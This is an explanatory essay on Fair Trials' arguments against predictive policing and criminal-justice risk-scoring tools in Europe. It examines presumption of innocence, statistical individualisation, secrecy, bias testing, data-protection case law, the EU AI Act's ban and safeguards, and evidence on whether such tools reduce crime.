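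Stigma without arrest may fall under the right to private life. In *Mikolajová v. Slovakia* (2011), police stated in their decision to close a case that a woman had assaulted her husband, although nobody had charged her and she had no way to clear her name. The Court found that this breached her right to private life. Fair Trials cited the case only for its definition of a charge, but that ruling is closer to the group's complaint. The comparison is imperfect, because a risk score is not a statement that someone has committed a crime.

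### Is the moral claim sound?

Police have always acted on risk. A detective who knows that a burglar has just left prison may drive past the burglar's house more often without finding him guilty of anything. On a narrow view, the presumption of innocence only governs how a court must treat an accusation about the past, so a forecast about the future cannot conflict with it.

Some legal philosophers interpret the presumption of innocence more broadly. Antony Duff, in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* (2013), argued that people owe one another different presumptions of innocence depending on their roles. A judge must presume a defendant innocent, but citizens and officials also owe one another a basic trust that they will not commit crimes. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, in *Preventive Justice* (2014), discuss a presumption of harmlessness, under which the state needs strong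 grounds, such as a conviction for a serious offence, before it restricts someone it considers dangerous.

Fair Trials seems to be defending a presumption of harmlessness rather than of innocence, and that presumption applies differently to the three systems. People on the Top600 have convictions, usually for serious crimes, so the city has some reason to watch them. The 15-year-old on the Top400 has only an arrest. The NDAS model was aimed at people with no history of serious violence, and it would have given police reason to distrust them partly because of who they knew.

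The objection that suspicion is not a verdict is also more convincing for a passing patrol car than for what happened in Amsterdam. An offer of housing or drug treatment is not a punishment, but repeated fines, home visits and a call to an employer are unpleasant in the way that punishment is, and the prosecutors themselves used the word "punish". Each fine was for a real infringement, as defenders of these measures could point out, but police singled this moped rider out because of the list and would have let most others off.

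It also matters whether people can control the facts that raise their scores. Someone can avoid a high score for robbery by not robbing people, but a child has no control over witnessing violence at home. Using such facts to offer help is no great injustice, but using them to decide whom to stop penalizes the child for what an adult did.

Fair Trials went too far when it wrote that predictive tools should not judge people on their past actions. Judges consider past actions whenever they decide on bail. If a defendant has twice threatened witnesses, a judge should consider that when deciding whether to release him, whether the information comes from a score or a police file.

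### Can group statistics tell us about one person?

Because a risk score describes a group, Fair Trials called the tools "incapable of making individualised predictions".

Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke tried to put numbers on this problem in a 2007 paper on the margins of error in violence prediction. Suppose 54 people in a group of 100 reoffend. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the size of the group, the 95% interval for the true rate is

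(*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)) / (1 + 3.84/*n*).

With *n* = 100, the interval is 44% to 63%. To get a margin of error for an individual, Hart and colleagues set *n* to 1, which widens the interval to 6%–95% and makes the tool look useless.

Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid rejected this method in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015). The interval measures how precisely the data estimate the group's rate, and the data still come from 100 people when an assessor applies the result to one. The figure of 54% already expresses the uncertainty about whether that person will reoffend. It may be a poor estimate for him if he differs from the group in relevant ways, but calculating the interval with a sample size of one doesn't measure that.

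Imrey and Dawid seem clearly right. Human experts also reason from groups. A probation officer who thinks a man is less dangerous now that he has stopped drinking has learned this from other men's cases. If we could learn nothing about individuals from group evidence, nobody could forecast anything about anyone.

A better version of the objection draws on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's example of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. A spectator picked at random probably sneaked in, but it would be wrong for a court to make him pay on that basis. The statistic is informative, but it would be the same if he had bought a ticket, whereas the testimony of a witness who saw him climb the fence depends on what he did.

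Lasagni and Contissa (2020) similarly argue in *When it is (also) algorithms and AI that decide on criminal matters* that the right to a fair hearing assumes an assessment of the particular defendant, which a probability for people like him cannot replace, however accurate. They cite *Göktepe v. Belgium* (2005), in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because a trial court had refused to ask the jury separate questions about each defendant's part in the aggravating circumstances of a crime.

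A risk score can be a sensible reason to offer someone help or to look more closely at a case, but it is a bad reason to punish anyone. A threat or the purchase of a weapon is different from a score because it is evidence of what this particular person intends.

### Secrecy and the right to answer back

To contest a score, a person must know that it exists, find out what went into it, understand how the system produced it and reach someone who can change it. Fair Trials argued that people can fail at each step.

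People get more notice under some systems than others. Amsterdam writes to families on the Top400, and the criteria are public. A driver stopped by police in Roermond had no obvious way of knowing that a Romanian number plate had raised the car's score.

Delia, software formerly called KeyCrime, shows the problem of commercial secrecy. Its developer built it with Milan police to link robberies by the same offender or gang and forecast the next one. It combines details such as the time, weapon, vehicle, and the robber's height and accent with camera footage and data on ethnicity. The company claims it analyses 1.5 million variables, but the developer has refused to publish its accuracy, calling its accuracy "unimportant". The company also says prosecutors can use Delia's links to convict someone of a series of crimes and not just the last, although the developer has said the software has "no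 scientific value in court".

Suppose police catch a man at one robbery and Delia links him to four earlier ones. His lawyer would need to know how often such links are wrong. He has the full protection of a criminal trial, because he is accused of crimes that have already happened.

Under European law, the defence must generally have access to the case file, a principle the European Court of Human Rights applied in *Beraru v. Romania* (2014). The defence must also be able to comment on material put before the court. This right was at issue in *Kuopila v. Finland* (2000), where the defendant never had the chance to answer a police report. EU Directive 2012/13 gives suspects access to documents essential for challenging an arrest or detention. The authorities can withhold some material, for instance to protect another person's life or an important public interest, but Fair Trials pointed out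 that commercial interests are not a valid reason.

American courts have been more tolerant of trade secrets. COMPAS, which estimates the risk of reoffending, uses 137 questions, but its developer kept the weights secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if they received written warnings about the tool's limits and did not let the score decide the sentence. A risk tool can be useful without being secret. The Public Safety Assessment, another American tool, uses nine factors with published weights, as Lasagni and Contissa note.

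Complexity is harder to fix. A defendant can check a simple points system by hand, but few people could follow all 509 decision trees in HART, the Durham tool. In 2020 Fair Trials called for disclosure in terms a layperson can understand and for access to technical experts. An expert could test whether changing one fact changes the score, and compare past predictions with what happened, without tracing every calculation. These checks would reveal many faults, but they might not give the defendant a reason he could understand and answer.

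Lasagni and Contissa connect this problem with the presumption of innocence. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the Court accepted that criminal law may contain presumptions against a defendant, but only within reasonable limits that leave room for a defence. They argue that a judge could breach Article 6 by relying heavily on a high score that the defendant has no practical way to rebut. This is a stronger legal argument than the claim that all prediction breaches Article 6, but it applies only in criminal proceedings.

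Prisoners in Catalonia can challenge a refusal of day release, but they have great difficulty challenging the risk score behind it. The score comes from a tool called RisCanvi. Staff interview a prisoner and enter up to 43 risk factors, including schooling, relatives' criminal history and "criminal or antisocial friends". The software then rates the prisoner's risk as low, medium or high. A committee can accept the rating or override it, but accepting is easier because an override requires a written justification. According to Fair Trials, judges hearing an appeal treat the prison authority as the decision-maker, even when the score was the main influence on the decision.

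Disclosure is most useful for correcting mistakes. Lawyers told Fair Trials of an assessment under OASys, the English and Welsh system, that wrongly recorded domestic violence because someone had mixed up two names. A person who sees that entry can have it corrected. Disclosure could also expose a bad error rate, provided someone has measured it. It helps much less when police are only watching a person, since without criminal proceedings there is no case file to request. The 15-year-old on the Top400 could read his entire record without finding an error. He objects to the city counting these facts against him, but no criminal court will hear that objection because nobody has charged him.

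## Why did Fair Trials ask for a ban instead of safeguards?

In 2020 Fair Trials thought that AI might improve criminal justice if the law controlled it strictly. A year later it told the European Commission that only a full ban would protect people from predictive systems. It relied on much the same evidence both times.

### From minimum standards to prohibition

In its 2020 policy paper, Fair Trials asked for an independent public impact assessment before any tool went into use, tests for bias before and after that point, and the exclusion of any tool that could not pass. It also wanted tools to be weighted in the defendant's favour, because doubt in a criminal case should benefit the accused. HART, the Durham tool, was weighted against the defendant. Fair Trials argued that a bail tool should favour release and treat detention as a last resort.

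In *Automating Injustice*, Fair Trials wrote that "No number of safeguards, short of a full statutory prohibition" would be enough for predictive tools. Its clearest reversal was on the difficulty of explaining AI. In 2020 it thought this should not be the sole reason for an outright ban, but in 2021 it called the difficulty a clear sign that these systems were incompatible with criminal justice.

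Fair Trials did not explain in either of its 2021 documents why it moved from safeguards to a ban. The change was smaller than it looks, because in 2020 Fair Trials had already offered governments a "strict choice" between collecting criminal justice data broken down by race and banning AI that assesses individuals. Most EU countries did not collect such data, so this condition would have ruled out many of the tools covered by the proposed ban. In its August 2021 consultation response, Fair Trials still listed "bare minimum" safeguards in case legislators refused a ban.

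### The safeguards in the draft AI Act

Under draft Article 9, developers of high-risk systems would have to remove risks "as far as possible" through design, but could accept some remaining risks. Fair Trials objected that discrimination is often part of the design. In Roermond, for example, police built the Sensing Project around a category of crime that excluded Dutch nationals. Risk management makes more sense for a tool like OASys, where developers could measure the weaker predictions for minority offenders and try to improve them.

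Draft Article 10 required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". A database of every stop and search in England and Wales could meet all four conditions and still show police searching Black people nine times as often as white people. It would be a perfect record of police activity, but developers cannot turn it into a record of crime because nobody has a list of the crimes that police missed.

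The draft also included a rule that developers examine their data for bias. Fair Trials called this optional, which seems wrong, since the draft listed it among the practices that developers had to address. Fair Trials' other complaints were better, because the draft gave no method or passing standard for the examination and did not cover the new data that police would feed into a system every day.

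Article 13 of the draft entitled "users", meaning police forces, to information about a system's accuracy, purpose and risks. People scored by the police had no such right, and the planned public database would contain less information than the police received.

Article 15 of the draft required an "appropriate level of accuracy" but didn't define it, so it was unclear whether HART would pass when only 52% of its high-risk predictions were correct. But Fair Trials went on to argue that accuracy in criminal justice should not be "any less than certain". Neither eyewitness testimony nor any forecast of human behaviour can meet that standard, so requiring it of predictive tools amounts to a ban.

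Fair Trials also found no clear way for a wrongly scored person to complain. The company that supplied a system would report malfunctions to the supervising authority and take corrective action itself, which Fair Trials considered a conflict of interest.

Fair Trials' last objections were to exemptions. Authorities could skip the usual conformity check for reasons of public security, and they did not have to tell people they were interacting with AI used to detect crime. Developers could reuse personal data to test new police systems. Fair Trials was suspicious of the word "test" because British police had stopped and arrested people during trials of facial recognition.

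It also claimed that the draft exempted Europol, the EU's police agency. This looks like a misreading, because the passage it quoted exempted foreign authorities and international organisations working under agreements with the EU, and mentioned Europol as a party to such agreements.

### Automation bias

Article 14 of the draft required human oversight by someone who understood the system's limits, stayed alert to automation bias and could disregard the output. Fair Trials welcomed this but doubted it would work. Research shows that even pilots, who are highly trained, give automated advice too much weight. An official who approves scores all day may also stop questioning them.

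Workplace rules can make officials even more likely to defer to a predictive tool. In its 2020 paper, Fair Trials reported that police in Avon and Somerset, in England, had to record and explain each disagreement with a predictive tool. An officer in a hurry would find it easier to agree. Fair Trials proposed instead that officials should be able to override a score easily when it counts against the defendant, but should have to give reasons for rejecting one that favours the defendant.

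Evidence from Kentucky suggests that such a rule is needed, but it also complicates the idea of automation bias. Alex Albright (2019) found that judges there were more likely to overrule a bail tool and impose harsher terms when the defendant was Black. The judges trusted the tool selectively, so their review added its own bias.

Fair Trials also wanted officials to write down how much weight they gave a score. That would expose some rubber-stamping, although an official can still accept the score and write the reasons afterwards. Fair Trials was also sceptical of the written warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court required for COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. The warnings omitted how often the scores were wrong, and judges who saw them in every case might soon stop reading them.

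### Testing for bias without data on ethnicity

Suppose a tool wrongly flags 120 of 1,000 people who will not reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority.

| | Minority wrongly flagged | Others wrongly flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 24 of 200 (12%) | 96 of 800 (12%) | 120 |
| Unequal errors | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 120 |

An inspector who does not know anyone's ethnicity sees 120 errors in both cases. Police and courts in much of the EU lack ethnicity data, so Fair Trials thought proper testing was not feasible there.

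There are ways round this serious obstacle. In 2024 the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit examined how a student finance agency selected people for fraud checks. The national statistics office supplied group totals on students' migration background, which showed that the agency had disproportionately selected students with a non-European background. Police could allow the same kind of check, though it would miss groups that birthplace does not identify, such as Roma families who have lived in a country for generations.

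Once testers find a bias, developers have to remove its source, which Fair Trials warned might leave the tool useless. The number of past arrests, for example, helps to predict future arrests, but it also reflects how often police stop people from a particular group. Deleting it removes some of the bias but also much of the tool's predictive power. Deleting data on sex can even create unfairness, because women reoffend less than men and a tool that ignores this will overestimate women's risk.

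How much removing a data point weakens a tool depends on the data point. Dutch police dropped the count of "non-Western" residents from their crime map, ostensibly because it served no useful purpose, and kept using the map. Fair Trials' warning is a good reason to test each tool with and without its suspect inputs, but it doesn't show that every tool would fail without them.

### The gap in data protection law

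EU law already restricted decisions that seriously affect someone and are based "solely" on automated processing, under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs police data. Fair Trials pointed out that nearly all criminal justice tools inform an official's decision, so authorities can argue that the decision isn't fully automated. It said that in Britain, human involvement could be as slight as ticking a box to accept the result. National law can also authorise fully automated decisions if it provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

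The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The law can therefore still apply to a score when a person makes the final decision.

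In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used her data. Giving her only a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

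Both cases were about the GDPR, which does not cover police work against crime. The SCHUFA reasoning should still apply fairly well to policing, since the police directive uses almost the same wording. If officers nearly always stop the people a system flags, a court could treat the flag as the decision. The Austrian ruling applies less well, because the directive's right of access does not expressly include the logic of an automated decision, and states can restrict access to protect investigations.

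A 2022 judgment on air passenger data, *Ligue des droits humains*, is closer to policing. The Court held that authorities screening passengers for terrorism and serious crime could not use self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. The Court let the screening continue under strict limits, so the judgment does not support the view that safeguards are always futile.

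### What the final AI Act did

The Act became law in 2024. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

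In Article 5(1)(d), "solely" refers to the grounds for the prediction, whereas in data protection law it refers to how far a machine makes the decision. A police force therefore cannot avoid the ban just by having an officer approve the score, but it may avoid it if the system also considers facts such as evidence of an earlier offence. The European Commission tried to prevent abuse of this by stating in its non-binding guidelines of February 2025 that the additional facts must be real, substantial and meaningful.

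The Commission also confirmed that the ban generally does not cover place-based systems, because they do not assess a particular person. The ban can apply if police use an area forecast to give a resident a risk score. A map of likely burglaries, which Fair Trials had wanted to prohibit, remains lawful.

The Act may also fail to cover the Roermond project. Its preamble lists nationality and type of car among the traits that cannot justify a prediction on their own, which fits the project's treatment of Romanian cars. But the final definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, whereas the draft expressly listed statistical and rule-based methods. If officers set the points for each car by hand, the project might not count as AI. Amsterdam's Top400, which selects young people using arrests and "care criteria", might fall outside the definition for the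 same reason.

Person-based systems outside the ban can still be high-risk. Here the final Act answers some of Fair Trials' objections from 2021.

| Objection to the draft | Final Act |
|---|---|
| No way to complain | Anyone can complain to the supervising authority (Article 85) |
| No explanation for the person affected | A person can ask what role the system played and for the main elements of the decision (Article 86), unless other law restricts this |
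| No duty to notify people | Authorities must tell people about high-risk systems used in decisions about them, but police follow the looser notice rules in the police directive (Article 26) |
| Too little public information | Police must register most high-risk systems, but in a section closed to the public (Article 49) |
| Weak rules on biased data | Developers must look for bias and take steps to reduce it, but the Act sets no pass mark (Article 10) |
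| Human oversight without written reasons | No general duty to write down how a score influenced a decision (Article 14) |
| Undefined accuracy | Still "appropriate" (Article 15) |
| Ways round the conformity check | Police can still start using a system in an emergency and ask for permission afterwards (Article 46) |

The rights to complain and to receive an explanation are real gains. Before European Parliament committees voted in 2023, Fair Trials' *Key EU Parliament votes tomorrow on major AI law* supported the ban along with rights to an explanation and a remedy, and a public register. But the final Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, a term governments may be tempted to interpret too broadly.

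Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. Nobody yet knows how well these safeguards work in European policing, or whether Fair Trials was right to predict that they would fail.

Fair Trials welcomed the partial ban as "an important step forward" but still wants a complete one. On its campaign page, *Artificial intelligence (AI), data and criminal justice*, it objects that significant exemptions remain.

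### Do the tools prevent crime?

An accurate forecast prevents a burglary only if police reach the right place, their presence deters the burglar, and the burglar does not go elsewhere. This is hard to measure because a patrol that prevents a predicted burglary makes the prediction look wrong.

German evaluations found little evidence that predictive policing reduces crime. In 2018 police in North Rhine-Westphalia evaluated SKALA, their burglary and car theft map, and found no robust statistical evidence that it led to arrests or prevented burglaries. Fair Trials also cited an independent study that found no significant influence on crime from Precobs, another burglary system. Dominik Gerstner's 2018 evaluation of a Precobs pilot in Baden-Württemberg was slightly more favourable, but he thought any reduction was probably moderate and hard to attribute to the software.

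Some later results are more promising. Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment in Philadelphia in which some police districts sent marked cars to predicted crime areas, some sent unmarked cars, and others only told officers about the predictions. Property crime was 31% lower than expected where marked cars patrolled, but the areas were so small and had so few crimes that this could have been chance. The other methods had no noticeable effect.

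In 2023, The Markup checked 23,631 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, by the company formerly called PredPol. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. That rate is very low, but burglaries are so rare that even a useful map would miss nearly every time. It matters more whether officers would have done better with a simpler map.

Many controlled studies have found that ordinary hot-spot policing reduces crime. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, described transparent place-based prediction as a natural extension of this approach in *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026). The institute supports careful use, with safeguards and proof that the tools work. But police can patrol hot spots without prediction software, and the Philadelphia experiment covered too few crimes to show that the software helped.

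Person-based lists have a worse record. Chicago police scored about 400,000 residents on their risk of involvement in violence. Jessica Saunders and colleagues (2016) studied an early version that listed 426 people. People on the list were no less likely to become shooting victims than similar people who were not on it, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Chicago dropped the programme in 2020, mainly because it was ineffective.

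Amnesty International concluded that there is "remarkably little published evidence" that risk profiling works in practice. That seems fair for police lists and maps. Weak evidence also makes a ban easier to justify, since police cannot lose much by giving up a tool that does little.

### What would a ban give up?

A ban could give up greater benefits in courts and prisons. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied an algorithm to bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that it could reduce missed court dates by up to 25% without detaining more people, or detain up to 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. Under Fair Trials' proposal, a court could not use such a tool even to release more defendants.

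These results come from a simulation, and judges do not always follow a tool's advice. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which Fair Trials cited, found that a bail tool brought no lasting increase in releases. Fair Trials also cited an experiment in which untrained volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) later found that people did worse than algorithms when they got no feedback after each case on whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback.

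The strongest reason to regulate these tools rather than ban them comes from Fair Trials' own evidence. If police records are skewed because officers stop too many Black people, then returning every decision to officers will not make policing fair. Software at least applies the same rule each time, and outsiders can test it on thousands of cases, which they cannot do with an officer's hunch.

Fair Trials could reply that a score makes a hunch look credible. It reported that Dutch police treated a place on the Top400 as evidence of criminality, even though unconfirmed police reports could help put someone there. An officer who sees only the list may miss weaknesses that an officer reading those reports might notice. This is a good argument against circulating lists without the reasons for each person's inclusion, but a strict disclosure rule could solve much of that problem.

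Some tools also steer people away from punishment. Fair Trials called the aims of Durham's rehabilitation programme "extremely positive" but objected to using HART to choose who could enter. Durham could offer places without an algorithm, but it would still have to decide who was suitable, and police officers might choose less fairly.

Fair Trials told members of the European Parliament that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had found automated police data analysis unconstitutional. In that 2023 judgment, the court struck down rules in Hesse and Hamburg because they set too few limits, but it accepted that police could use such analysis under a stricter law.

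### Liberty and Amnesty

Campaigners still disagree about the remedy. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a 2026 petition by the British civil liberties group Liberty, asks for binding rules on data, independent testing before and during use, and a named person responsible for every AI-assisted decision. People affected would have a right to know and to challenge the decision, and a regulator would enforce the rules. Liberty would ban systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. The petition covers all police AI, so it does not necessarily mean that Liberty now accepts predictive programs, which it urged police to abandon altogether in 2019.

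Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) calls for a ban on these systems in law enforcement, migration and social security, even when a human makes the final decision. The ban would also cover systems that follow simple rules, which the EU's definition of AI leaves out. Amnesty International believes that no technical fix can make risk profiling neutral, because data about people always reflects social injustice.

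The petition's rules would let police keep a tool that passed the tests. Amnesty would forbid a bail algorithm even if it sent fewer people to jail and treated ethnic groups more equally than judges do.
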